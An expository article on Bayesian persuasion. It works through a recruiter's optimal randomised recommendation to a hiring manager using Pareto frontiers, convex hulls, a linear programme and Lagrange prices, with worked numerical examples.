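# Designing optimal randomised recommendations with Pareto frontiers and convex hulls

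## The design problem: an informed adviser and a decision maker with a threshold

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how to influence someone's choice by controlling what he learns, without payments or threats. The decision maker is rational. He knows who designed the information and why, and he revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, places persuasion alongside two more familiar ways of changing behaviour, altering people's incentives and making the desired act easier.

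Recommending one option out of several is a basic problem of this kind. Suppose a recruiter has assessed eight candidates for a single post and a manager has to hire one of them. She knows what each candidate is worth to him and what each is worth to her. The two scales disagree, perhaps because her bonus depends on how long people stay and his on what they produce this year. He knows which eight pairs of values lie in the files on his desk, but he cannot tell which file holds which pair. Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky (2019), in *The Secretary Recommendation Problem*, study this split between an HR department that evaluates and a boss who hires, and they illustrate it with these values:

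| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the manager (ρ) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Worth to the recruiter (ξ) | 8 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The recruiter is the sender, who is informed and makes a recommendation, and the manager is the receiver, who chooses. The two numbers under each candidate are a pair (ρ, ξ), where ρ is the candidate's value to the receiver and ξ the value to the sender. Candidate 3, at (6, 10), is the sender's favourite but a poor hire for the receiver. Candidate 8, at (16, 2), is the receiver's favourite but nearly the worst outcome for the sender.

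A signal is whatever the sender tells the receiver after reading the files. A signalling rule sets in advance which signal she sends in each situation. The rule can involve chance, for example by having her toss a coin and recommend candidate 3 on heads and candidate 5 on tails.

If the receiver ignores her and picks a file blind, he can expect the average of the ρ row, 72/8 = 9, because the files look alike to him beforehand. This is his threshold, μ, and he will follow her recommendations only if following is worth at least 9 to him on average. A rule is persuasive if he never gains by departing from what it recommends. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, call a problem like this, where every ordering of the options is equally likely, a symmetric instance.

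### Where the problem comes from

The mathematics began with Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who studied repeated games in which only one of the two opponents knows which game they are playing. The informed player's moves give away part of what he knows, so he has to decide how much to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) acknowledge that debt in *Bayesian Persuasion* and turn the idea into a general model of one sender and one receiver. The subject is also called information design. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the wider field of designing rules for self-interested participants, Novikov (2026) counts it among the branches that emerged between 2006 and 2026.

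Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor presents nothing informative, she acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent. He can do better with an investigation that groups some innocent defendants with the guilty. Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), explain this with bins. The prosecutor starts with three guilty defendants in a bin marked "convict" and seven innocent ones in a bin marked "acquit", then moves innocent defendants across one at a time. The judge convicts everyone in the first bin as long as it holds no more than three innocent defendants. With three, she convicts 60 percent of all defendants, although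 she knows both that only 30 percent are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor built the test.

Hahn and colleagues applied the model to hiring. They also represented it geometrically, plotting each candidate as a point with ρ on the horizontal axis and ξ on the vertical. The upper edge of the region that the points span gives the sender's best rule.

### The order of moves, and commitment

For the recruiter and the manager, the sequence that Gradwohl and colleagues set out runs as follows.

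1. Both people know the eight value pairs and know that the files lie in random order.
2. The sender chooses a signalling rule and shows it to the receiver.
3. Chance settles the order of the files, and the sender reads them.
4. She sends the signal that the rule prescribes, drawing lots where it calls for them.
5. The receiver picks a file, and both people get the values of the candidate inside.

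In Hahn and colleagues' model, candidates arrive one at a time and the signals are HIRE and NOT, but the sender still fixes her rule before she sees any of them.

The demanding assumption is commitment, which means that the sender binds herself to a rule at step 2 and follows it at step 4. Under the coin-toss rule she will sometimes have to recommend candidate 5, who is worth 8 to her, when she would rather recommend candidate 3 and get 10. If she could secretly ignore the coin, she would, and a manager who suspected this would stop listening. Assuming commitment rules this out, and the assumption matters most for lotteries, because *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) proves that when a sender without commitment can back her statements with evidence, no randomised optimum is an equilibrium.

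The assumption of commitment is more reasonable when something outside the model holds the adviser to her rule, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this happens. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, under *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. Schools publish grading policies and apply them to thousands of students, and Kamenica points out that it does not matter if the school already knows each student's ability, so long as the public knows how the school turns ability into grades. A recruiter who fills hundreds of posts a year is in a similar position, since managers can compare her record with the rule she announced, but a recruiter who fills a single post and then leaves the firm is not.

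Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as she would in any other communication game with the same preferences and beliefs. The model is therefore useful even when nobody can commit, because the sender's best result with commitment is an upper bound on what she can achieve without it.

### What the values measure

The model values a lottery between candidates at the probability-weighted average of their values. This is valid only if ρ and ξ are cardinal utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Stefánsson sets out the conditions in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. The person can compare any two lotteries, and his preferences never run in a circle. Given a better, a middle and a worse lottery, he finds some mixture of the better and the worse exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). If he likes one lottery at least as much as another,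 he still does when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion (independence). He also cares only about the final probabilities, however many stages the gamble has. For such a person, each outcome can be given a number so that he always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

Expected value is the right quantity by construction, because the manager's values are derived from his choices between gambles. To find the value of candidate 6, we can offer him a choice between candidate 6 for certain and a lottery over his best and worst candidates, 8 and 1, whose values are 16 and 1. If he is indifferent when the lottery gives candidate 8 with probability 0.8, then the value of candidate 6 is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 1 = 13.

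The values of ρ already account for his attitude to risk. Suppose ρ is the square root of the profit a candidate brings in, in thousands of pounds. Candidate 3 then brings in £36,000 and candidate 5 £144,000. A coin toss between them has an average profit of £90,000 but an average ρ of 9, so he values it the same as a certain £81,000. The £9,000 difference is due to his risk aversion. Reducing the 9 further because the toss is risky would count that risk aversion twice.

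Rescaling either person's values doesn't change the problem. If we replace every ρ by a + bρ, with b positive, a lottery's average becomes a + b times the old average, because its probabilities add up to one. The threshold becomes a + bμ, so the same lotteries meet it. (If hiring nobody is a real alternative, its value must be rescaled too.) The same holds for ξ, with its own a and b, so the model never compares the manager's satisfaction with the recruiter's, and adding a ρ to a ξ has no meaning.

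A change to ρ that preserves only the ranking can alter the manager's decision. Squaring every ρ, for example, leaves his ordering of the eight candidates unchanged but raises the threshold to 107.5. The coin toss between candidates 3 and 5 then averages 90, so he would refuse it, although he would have accepted it before the squaring.

Some people's choices do not fit any such scale. Stefánsson describes the best-known case, due to the economist Maurice Allais. One gamble pays £2,500 on 33 of 34 tickets and nothing on the other, and the alternative pays £2,400 on every ticket. Many people take the sure £2,400. If both options gain 66 blank tickets, many of them switch to the £2,500 gamble, although by independence the blanks should make no difference. For a manager like this, averages of ρ do not determine whether he will follow a recommendation. This may matter little in the hiring problem,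 because following advice and picking blind are both gambles, and neither offers the certainty that attracts people in Allais's case.

In this literature, an ordinal player has a utility of 1 for their favourite option and 0 for every other, so they care only about the probability of getting the favourite. An ordinal manager wants only candidate 8, and by picking blind he finds that candidate one time in eight. The recruiter therefore needs to recommend candidate 8 only one time in eight, and she can name candidate 3 the other seven. With more candidates his blind chance shrinks further, and Hahn and colleagues show that an ordinal sender's chance of placing her favourite approaches certainty as the number grows. A cardinal manager is much harder to satisfy, because having to give him an average of 9 rules out most of what the recruiter would like to do.

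### Why a recommendation is enough

The sender would gain nothing over a bare recommendation, such as "take this one", by writing long assessments, grading the files, revealing a few facts about each or otherwise saying more.

Any signalling rule can be replaced by one that only recommends a file. The new rule runs the original in private, works out which file the receiver would pick after the resulting signal, and announces that file. When he hears "take the fourth file", he learns only that one of the original signals leading to the fourth file came up. The fourth file was his best choice after every one of those signals, so it is still his best choice when he averages over them. He follows the recommendation, and everyone gets what the original rule gave them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general result and note its likeness to the revelation principle in mechanism design, by which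 a designer can restrict herself to asking people directly for their private information. That designer takes what people know as given, whereas the sender here chooses what the receiver learns.

This argument lets the sender choose only how often to recommend each candidate, subject to the receiver's willingness to follow, instead of considering every possible message. It assumes that the sender can name any of the options, whereas Gradwohl and colleagues study senders who have fewer signals than options.

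When the receiver is indifferent, the convention is that he does what the sender prefers. Without this convention, the problem would often have no solution. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge indifferent between conviction and acquittal. If the judge acquitted in a tie, the prosecutor would have to put slightly fewer innocent people in the "convict" bin. However small the reduction, a smaller one would be better, so no rule would be best. For this reason, Kamenica observes that in any equilibrium that leaves the receiver indifferent, the receiver must break the tie in the sender's favour, unless two of the receiver's actions are exact duplicates. In practice, a sender who doubts that the receiver will do this can leave him slightly above his threshold, and the resulting loss to her can be as small as she likes.

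### Honesty and silence

The two simplest rules are to reveal everything and to reveal nothing. With the eight candidates, both serve the recruiter badly.

If she labels every file truthfully, the manager hires candidate 8, which gives him 16 and her 2. If she keeps quiet, he picks at random, which gives him 9 on average and her 44/8 = 5.5. (Hahn and colleagues print 6.5 for her average, but the values they list add up to 44.) She does worse than this if she always recommends her favourite. The manager knows her rule, so he infers that the recommended file is worth only 6 to him and picks at random among the other seven, which average about 9.4 for him and 4.9 for her. A well-chosen lottery would give her 9 on average.

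Gradwohl and colleagues give a smaller example with a shop, a customer and three products. One product is worth 1 to the shop and nothing to the customer, another is worth 1 to the customer and nothing to the shop, and the third is worth nothing to either. The shop earns 0 if it is fully honest and 1/3 if it says nothing. It also earns 0 if it always recommends its own favourite, because the customer then avoids whatever it recommends. The paper gives 1/3 for the best rule too, which cannot be right, because the shop can recommend its own favourite two-thirds of the time and the customer's favourite the rest. The customer then gets 1/3 whether he complies or switches, so he complies, and the shop earns 2/3.

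Honesty is best for the sender when she and the receiver favour the same option, because he then chooses it of his own accord. Silence is best when their interests are exactly opposed, a result that Liang sets as an exercise. If each candidate's ξ were 17 − ρ, any rule that gave the manager his 9 would leave the recruiter with at most 8, which she would get by saying nothing. The recruiter's actual values lie between these cases. Candidates 5 and 7 are good for both people, while candidates 1 and 3 are good mainly for her. By mixing recommendations of 1 and 3 with recommendations of 5 and 7, she can still make it worthwhile for the manager to follow them.

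## Computing the best mixture of two options

The recruiter still has to choose which candidates to mix and with what probabilities. She can easily rule out candidate 1, who is worth 8 to her, the same as candidate 5, but gives the manager 1 instead of 12. It is harder to tell whether she should mix candidate 3 with candidate 5, 7, 8, or several of them. Hahn and colleagues find the best mixture by plotting the candidates as points. The best rule is a coin toss between candidates 3 and 5, which is worth 9 to her and 9 to the manager.

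### Lotteries as points

A lottery between candidates can also be plotted, with its average ρ on the horizontal axis and its average ξ on the vertical axis. If the recruiter recommends a with probability α and b with probability 1 − α, the manager expects αρ_a + (1 − α)ρ_b and the recruiter expects αξ_a + (1 − α)ξ_b. As α goes from 0 to 1, the lottery's point moves along the straight line from b to a. The coin toss between candidates 3 and 5 is at the midpoint of the line between them, (9, 9).

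Lotteries over three candidates fill in a triangle. Lotteries over all eight fill in a larger region, the convex hull of the points. Its outline is like a rubber band stretched around nails at the eight points. The band would touch, in clockwise order, candidates 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 2, and candidates 4 and 6 would lie inside it.

The manager's threshold is a vertical line at ρ = 9. A lottery on or to the right of this line gives him at least as much as picking blind, which is enough to make him follow the recommendation in a symmetric instance, as the next section explains. The recruiter therefore wants the highest point of the hull that is on or to the right of the line.

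### The procedure

1. Compute μ, the average ρ of all the options.
2. Sort the options by ρ. Where several have the same ρ, keep only the one with the highest ξ.
3. Go through the sorted list from left to right and build a chain, adding each option to its end. After each addition, look at the last three options in the chain. If the middle one lies on or below the straight line between the other two, drop it and check the new last three.
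4. Keep the part of the chain that runs from the sender's favourite to the right. This is the Pareto frontier.
5. If the favourite's ρ is at least μ, always recommend the favourite and stop.
6. Otherwise, find the neighbours a and b on the frontier with ρ_a < μ ≤ ρ_b, and set α = (μ − ρ_b)/(ρ_a − ρ_b).
7. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Recommend a if it is at most α, and b if it is larger.

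Hahn and colleagues call this calculation the Pareto procedure. They do not specify how to build the hull. Steps 2 and 3 use A. M. Andrew's 1979 method. The formula in step 6 comes from setting the manager's expected value, αρ_a + (1 − α)ρ_b, equal to μ and solving for α.

With the eight candidates, who are already in order of ρ, step 3 goes as follows.

| Candidate added | Candidate dropped | Chain afterwards |
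|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1–3 |
| 4 | none | 1–3–4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1–3–5 |
| 6 | none | 1–3–5–6 |
| 7 | 6 | 1–3–5–7 |
| 8 | none | 1–3–5–7–8 |

Candidate 2 drops out when candidate 3 is added, because the line from candidate 1 to candidate 3 has a height of 8.8 at ρ = 3, above candidate 2's ξ of 1. Candidates 4 and 6 drop out in the same way.

The recruiter's favourite is candidate 3, so the frontier is 3–5–7–8. Candidate 1 is also on the upper edge of the hull, but both people prefer candidate 3, so candidate 1 is not on the frontier. From 3 to 5, the recruiter loses 2 and the manager gains 6. From 5 to 7, the recruiter loses 2 and the manager gains 2, and from 7 to 8, the recruiter loses 4 and the manager gains 2. The slopes of the three segments are therefore −1/3, −1 and −2.

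The line at ρ = 9 crosses the segment between candidates 3 and 5. This gives α = (9 − 12)/(6 − 12) = 1/2 and OPT = ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. If the recruiter had to recommend the same candidate every time, she could choose only among 5, 6, 7 and 8, since the others give the manager less than 9. Her best payoff would then be 8.

The recruiter's values determine which two candidates she mixes, but the odds for that pair depend only on ρ. If candidate 3 were worth 11 to her instead of 10, she would still toss a fair coin between candidates 3 and 5. Hahn and colleagues rescale the values before they start, which also leaves α at 1/2.

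The manager gains nothing from this arrangement, since he expects 9 whether he follows the recommendation or picks a file at random. Hahn and colleagues point out that the receiver gains nothing whenever the sender has to use a lottery, because she gives him exactly the threshold and keeps the rest of the gain.

### How much work it takes

Sorting n options takes time proportional to n log n. The scan in step 3 is quicker because each option enters the chain once and leaves at most once. A spreadsheet can handle thousands of options this way.

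The sender can avoid sorting if she knows the threshold and needs only the one segment that crosses it. Her problem is then a small case of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which someone picks one item from each of several groups without exceeding a budget. She has only one group, the eight candidates. *An O(n) algorithm for the multiple-choice knapsack linear program* (Dyer, 1984) gives a method that solves the version allowing fractions of items in time proportional to n.

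Sometimes there are too many options to list. An adviser who recommends routes through a road network, for example, may be able to find the best route for any given weighting of her interests and the driver's without listing every route. Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten (2025), in *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a search for such problems. It starts from two known points on the frontier, chooses the weights under which they tie, and looks for an option that scores higher. If there is one, it is a new corner, and the search repeats on either side of it.

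In the hiring problem, the search starts from candidates 3 and 8, the two people's favourites. The weight on ρ is the difference between these candidates' ξ values, which is 8, and the weight on ξ is the difference between their ρ values, which is 10. Both candidates then score 148, and candidate 5 has the highest score, 176. Candidate 5 is to the right of the threshold, so only the segment between 3 and 5 matters. These two tie at 72 when the weights are 2 on ρ and 6 on ξ. No other candidate scores more, so the recruiter has her segment after two passes through the list.

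### A favourite that meets the threshold, and ties

Step 5 covers the case where the two people's interests align. Suppose candidate 3 were worth 10 to the manager instead of 6. The average would rise to 9.5, which is less than 10, so the recruiter would recommend candidate 3 every time and get 10, the most she can get from anyone. The manager would also get 10, so in this case he does gain half a point from the advice compared with picking blind.

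Computing the hull also requires some care when values are equal. Hahn and colleagues assume for simplicity that no two values are equal, but their formula for α still handles ties. If ρ_a = ρ_b, which happens when a and b are the same option, they set α to 1, which avoids dividing by zero. If a and b are worth the same to the sender and differ only in ρ, they set α to 0, so the sender always recommends b. This gives the receiver more without reducing the sender's value. For the same reason, if the sender has two equal favourites, the frontier should start at the one the receiver prefers.

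An option may also lie exactly on the threshold line. With a threshold of 12, the formula gives α = 0 for candidates 3 and 5, so the recruiter always recommends candidate 5.

### An option that only a lottery beats

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for both people and better for at least one. Dominated options are never needed, but some undominated options are not worth considering either. For example, suppose a ninth candidate is worth 9 to the manager and 8.5 to the recruiter. The average ρ is still 81/9 = 9, so the threshold does not change. No other candidate dominates the ninth, because candidate 3 is worse for the manager and candidates 5 to 8 are worse for the recruiter.

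Without lotteries, the recruiter would always recommend candidate 9 and get a payoff of 8.5. The coin toss between candidates 3 and 5 gives the manager the same payoff of 9 and raises the recruiter's to 9, so she should never recommend candidate 9. The scan in step 3 removes candidate 9 when it reaches candidate 5, because the line from 3 to 5 passes half a point above candidate 9.

Mota and colleagues distinguish three kinds of undominated option. A supported extreme point is a corner of the frontier, like candidates 3, 5, 7 and 8. A supported non-extreme point lies on a straight stretch between corners, where candidate 9 would be if it were worth exactly 9 to the recruiter. An unsupported point, like the actual candidate 9, lies below such a stretch. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) lists "supported" among the terms that authors define in conflicting ways.

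The weighted-sum method, which *ParetoChat* (2026) traces to Zadeh in 1963, looks for good compromises by giving each person's interest a weight and adding up the results. No choice of weights makes it select an unsupported point. Suppose the recruiter scores each candidate by ξ + λρ, where λ is the weight on the manager's value. Candidate 9 scores at least as high as candidate 3 only if λ is at least 1/2, and at least as high as candidate 5 only if λ is at most 1/6, so no λ gives candidate 9 the highest score. *ParetoChat* treats this as a shortcoming because its user has to settle on one option and may want an unsupported one. A sender who can use lotteries loses nothing by using the method, because some lottery is always better for her than an unsupported option.

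If candidate 9 were worth exactly 9 to the recruiter, she could recommend candidate 9 every time, toss her coin between 3 and 5, or alternate between the two, and everyone's expected payoff would be the same. She might prefer the single candidate because it is easier to announce and to check. The scan in step 3 would discard it, so a sender with this preference should drop only the options that lie strictly below the line. If candidate 9 were worth 9.5 to her, it would become a corner of the frontier, and she would recommend it every time.

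A sender who cannot randomise loses an amount that depends on the gap in value between the two ends of the segment. Shao (2026), in *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing*, studies a seller who must set one price for each of many products while keeping an overall profit margin. He cannot mix two prices for the same product, so he solves the problem as if he could and then rounds to the safer price. Shao proves that rounding loses at most the difference in value between two neighbouring corners of the hull. In the hiring problem, candidate 5 is the safer one, and the bound is 10 − 8 = 2. The actual loss is α times the difference, which is 1 point with the original eight candidates and half a point when candidate 9 is available.

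### The linear programme

The recruiter's problem can also be written algebraically. Let x_i be the probability that she recommends candidate i. Then she has to solve the following.

```
maximise     x₁ξ₁ + x₂ξ₂ + … + xₙξₙ
subject to   x₁ρ₁ + x₂ρ₂ + … + xₙρₙ ≥ μ
             x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1
             x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ≥ 0
```

This is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Standard software solves it directly, and the sender can add further constraints, such as a cap on how often she may recommend any one candidate. With such caps, the two-option result below no longer applies, and she may need to mix more than two candidates.

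Hahn and colleagues use the programme to show that no rule can do better than the Pareto procedure. For any rule that the manager would follow, let x_i be the probability that it leads him to hire candidate i. The manager could have ignored the rule and hired the candidate in a fixed position, which is worth μ to him on average, so the rule must give him at least μ. He hires exactly one person, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rule's probabilities therefore satisfy every constraint of the programme, and its value to the recruiter cannot exceed the programme's maximum.

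### Why two options are enough

The recruiter never needs to mix more than two candidates. Any lottery that the manager would accept corresponds to a point in the hull. The point directly above it in the plot, on the hull's upper edge, gives the manager the same expected value, so the manager would accept that too, and gives the recruiter at least as much. The upper edge consists of straight segments between neighbouring corners, so a lottery over at most two candidates achieves that point.

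This lottery may still give the manager more than he requires. If it lies to the right of the favourite, the recruiter can raise her own value by sliding it left along the frontier until it reaches the threshold line or the favourite. If it lies to the left, she can replace it with the favourite, which is better for both. She ends up with either one candidate or a lottery between two neighbours on the frontier.

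The same result follows from counting constraints, and this proof extends to problems with more constraints. Suppose a lottery gives positive probability to three or more candidates. The recruiter picks three and wants to change their probabilities while keeping their sum and the manager's expected value fixed. This gives two linear equations in three unknowns, so some nonzero change satisfies both, and so does its reverse. At least one of these two changes does not lower the recruiter's own expected value. She moves in that direction until one of the probabilities reaches zero, which removes a candidate. She can repeat this until at most two remain.

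For example, the lottery that recommends candidates 3, 4 and 7 with probability 1/3 each gives the manager an expected value of (6 + 7 + 14)/3 = 9, so he would accept it. It gives the recruiter (10 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 6.67. She can move probability from candidate 4 to candidates 3 and 7, in the ratio 7 to 1, without changing the manager's expected value. When candidate 4's probability reaches zero, candidate 3 has probability 5/8, candidate 7 has 3/8, and the recruiter's expected value is 8.5. On the plot, the lottery has moved straight up from the centre of the triangle 3–4–7 to its top side.

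Two candidates are thus enough, but some pairs are better than others, and replacing candidate 7 with candidate 5 raises the recruiter's value again to 9. One member of the pair has to be below the threshold and the other at or above it, so we can check the answer by trying all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. With candidate 3 as the lower member, the recruiter gets 9 with candidate 5, 7.86 with 6, 8.5 with 7 and 7.6 with 8.

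If the manager receives more than his threshold, the surplus counts as one more unknown. By the same argument, at most two unknowns are then positive. They are either two candidates with no surplus, or one candidate and possibly a surplus, and steps 5 and 6 of the procedure handle these two cases separately. Researchers use this kind of counting on much harder problems. *Covering and packing mixed-integer linear programs with a fixed number of constraints* (2025), for example, uses the fact that a programme with two constraints has at most two fractional variables at any corner of its feasible region, so the loss from rounding them is limited.

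### The slope as a price

At the recruiter's best point, the frontier has a slope of −1/3, so she loses 1/3 of a unit for each extra unit the manager demands. If he demanded 10 instead of 9, she would have to move a probability of 1/6 from candidate 3 to candidate 5. He would gain 6 × 1/6 = 1, and she would lose 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

The Lagrange multiplier, 1/3, gives a quick way to check that 9 is the maximum. We credit the recruiter with 1/3 of a point for every point that a candidate is worth to the manager, so each candidate scores ξ + ρ/3.

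| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ + ρ/3 | 8.33 | 2 | 12 | 6.33 | 12 | 9.33 | 10.67 | 7.33 |

No candidate scores above 12, so no lottery can have an average score above 12. An acceptable lottery gives the manager at least 9, which contributes at least 3 points to its score. That leaves the recruiter with at most 9, and the coin toss gives her exactly 9. The best lottery mixes the two candidates that tie for the highest score.

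Gradwohl and colleagues describe the price geometrically. If a straight edge with a slope of −1/3 is lowered onto the hull from above without turning, it comes to rest on the segment between candidates 3 and 5. Gradwohl and colleagues let the frontier begin with a horizontal line at the sender's favourite and end with a vertical line at the receiver's, so that a line of any slope from 0 to −∞ touches it somewhere. A corner corresponds to a range of slopes. For example, an edge with any slope between −1/3 and −1 would come to rest on candidate 5 alone. When the set of candidates varies, the sender has to find a single slope to use for every set.

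As the threshold rises, the recruiter moves along the frontier and the price goes up.

| Threshold | Recommended candidates | OPT | Price of one more point for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 to 12 | 3 and 5 | 12 − μ/3 | 1/3 |
| 12 to 14 | 5 and 7 | 20 − μ | 1 |
| 14 to 16 | 7 and 8 | 34 − 2μ | 2 |

There is no solution when μ is above 16, because no candidate is worth that much to him. As μ increases, OPT stays at 10 and then follows the frontier. The graph of OPT consists of straight pieces and is concave, meaning that it bends downwards.

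The concavity doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the recruiter can always mix two lotteries. Suppose one lottery meets a threshold of 8 and another meets a threshold of 14. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which to use, she meets a threshold of 11 and gets the average of the two values, so her best lottery for 11 must be at least as good. With these candidates it gives her 8.33, while the average of her best values at 8 and 14 is 7.67.

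*Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*, a lecture from the Zuse Institute Berlin, proves that the optimal value of any linear programme is piecewise linear in a constraint's right-hand side, which here is μ. The slope is the value that a companion problem, the dual, assigns to that constraint. The function bends upwards in the slides, which treat minimisation, but downwards here because the recruiter is maximising. Where two pieces meet, the dual has more than one solution. For example, at a threshold of 12, the recruiter loses 1 if the manager asks for one point more but gains only 1/3 if he asks for one point less.

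The prices also give a second way to find the optimum, starting from the manager's side. Shao uses it for the multiple-choice knapsack problem, following earlier work. It starts with candidate 8, who gives the manager 16 and the recruiter 2. The manager needs only 9, so the recruiter can give up 7 points of his value, and she should do so where she gains the most per point. Moving from candidate 8 to 7 lowers his value by 2 and raises hers by 4. Moving from 7 to 5 lowers his by 2 and raises hers by 2. Moving from 5 to 3 would lower his by 6 and raise hers by 2, but she has only 3 points left to give up, so she goes halfway and gains 1. Her total is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9.

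Candidates who are never recommended still affect the result, because they count towards the manager's average. If candidate 2 withdrew, the average would rise from 9 to 9.86, and the recruiter's best value would fall from 9 to 8.71. If someone instead added a ninth file that was worth nothing to either of them, the average would drop to 8 and she would get 9.33. She would get the same if candidate 8, the manager's favourite, withdrew. In this model a recruiter gains by padding the shortlist with hopeless candidates, as long as the manager has no better alternative than picking from it at random. If he could hire someone worth 11 to him through an agency, his threshold would be 11 whoever was on the shortlist. The recruiter would then recommend candidate 3 only one time in six, and get 8.33.

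### When one person wants only a favourite

The same construction covers ordinal players. Their values are 1 for the favourite and 0 for everyone else, and the procedure runs as before.

Suppose the recruiter is ordinal and the manager is not. Candidate 3 moves to (6, 1), and everyone else moves down to the horizontal axis. The upper edge of the hull is now the straight line from candidate 3 to the rightmost point, candidate 8 at (16, 0). The threshold is still 9, so α = (9 − 16)/(6 − 16) = 0.7. The recruiter gets her favourite with probability 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the cardinal problem.

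She does better by this measure because she no longer cares whom she recommends the rest of the time, and candidate 8 makes up the manager's shortfall with the smallest probability. Under her original values, the lottery would be worth only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to her, less than she would get by always recommending candidate 5.

In general, an ordinal sender whose favourite falls short of the threshold μ gets that favourite with probability (ρ_max − μ)/(ρ_max − ρ_fav), where ρ_max is the receiver's highest value and ρ_fav is the favourite's value to the receiver. This probability is at least 1/n, because recommending at random always meets the threshold, and it can equal 1/n. For example, if every other candidate were worth 16 to the manager, the average would be 14.75 and the recruiter could recommend candidate 3 only one time in eight.

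Now suppose the manager is the ordinal one. Candidate 8 moves to (1, 2), and all the others move to the vertical axis, where candidate 3 is the highest at (0, 10). The frontier is the line between candidates 3 and 8. With his threshold of 1/8, the formula gives α = (1/8 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 7/8, which matches the earlier count of seven times in eight. With n candidates, the same calculation gives 1 − 1/n if the two people have different favourites. If they have the same favourite, the recruiter recommends that candidate. Hahn and colleagues call the resulting rule the Elementary mechanism.

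With eight candidates, the recruiter's expected value against this ordinal manager is 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 2 = 9, which happens to equal her value in the cardinal problem. The two values can differ when the list is longer. Suppose 92 more candidates apply, all below the frontier and worth 9 to a cardinal manager on average. Against a cardinal manager, the threshold stays at 9 and the recruiter still gets 9, but against an ordinal manager she gets 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92.

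## Turning the mixture into recommendations the receiver will follow

The recruiter's best lottery is a fair coin toss between candidates 3 and 5. To use it, she must turn the result of the toss into a message the manager is willing to act on.

### The signalling rule

If all eight files are on the manager's desk, she proceeds as follows.

1. Check that the files lie in random order, and shuffle them if they do not.
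2. Toss the coin in private. Heads selects candidate 3 and tails selects candidate 5.
3. Find the selected candidate's file and name its position, for example "take the fourth file".

If the candidates come in one at a time, in random order, and the manager has to accept or reject each one immediately, the recruiter tosses the coin before the first interview. She says HIRE when the selected candidate comes in and NOT for everyone else. Hahn and colleagues call this the Pareto mechanism. She must know all eight value pairs at the start, and the manager must not learn the values of people he has turned down.

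She must toss the coin only once. If she tossed a separate coin for candidates 3 and 5 when each arrived, saying HIRE on heads, both coins would land tails one time in four and she would recommend nobody.

The manager must not see the coin either. If he saw heads, he would know that the fourth file held candidate 3, who is worth 6 to him, and that the other seven candidates averaged 66/7, or about 9.43, so he would take one of those instead. After tails he would follow the recommendation and get 12. His expected value would rise from 9 to 10.71, and the recruiter's would fall from 9 to 6.43.

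### Why the manager follows

The proof that the manager follows the recommendations uses two averages. Let H be the expected ρ of a candidate when the recruiter says HIRE, and N the expected ρ when she says NOT. Because the order is random, H is the same whichever round she says HIRE in, and N is the same in every round where she says NOT.

Now suppose the manager decides to hire the first person who comes in, whatever the recruiter says. That person is a random draw from the eight, so he can expect μ. The recruiter says HIRE in the first round with probability 1/n, where n is the number of candidates, and NOT otherwise. This gives

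```
(1/n) × H + ((n − 1)/n) × N = μ
```

The lottery gives the manager at least μ, so H ≥ μ. The two values must average to μ, so N ≤ μ. He therefore gains nothing by refusing a candidate after HIRE, since anyone he took later would be worth only N to him. He also gains nothing by taking a candidate after NOT, because waiting for HIRE gives him H.

With the eight candidates, H is 9, so N must also be 9. We can check this by counting. If the coin selects candidate 3, the other seven average 66/7, and if it selects candidate 5, they average 60/7. The mean of these two averages is 9.

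A run of NOTs doesn't change what the manager expects from waiting. After three NOTs, he knows that the selected candidate is among the five still to come, but it is still equally likely to be candidate 3 or candidate 5, so his expected value is still 9. After seven, he knows that the last person is the selected one, who is also worth 9 on average.

The equation is a special case of the central constraint in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Bayes' rule requires the receiver's beliefs after the signals to average to his prior belief, and it restricts them in no other way. If one message raises the value of a file, the others have to lower it.

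When the manager hears "take the fourth file", he learns that it holds either candidate 3 or candidate 5, whereas before it could have held anyone. But every file's average is still 9, so this doesn't help him choose. If she always recommended candidate 5 instead, H would be 12 and N would be 60/7, or about 8.57, and the advice would be worth 3 points to him.

All the files are worth 9 to him, so he follows the recommendation only because of the tie-breaking convention, unless the recruiter weights the coin slightly towards candidate 5.

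### Why no other rule does better

The manager can always ignore the recruiter and get μ, so any rule that he follows satisfies the constraints of the linear programme and gives her at most 9. The coin toss gives her exactly 9 and is persuasive, so it is optimal.

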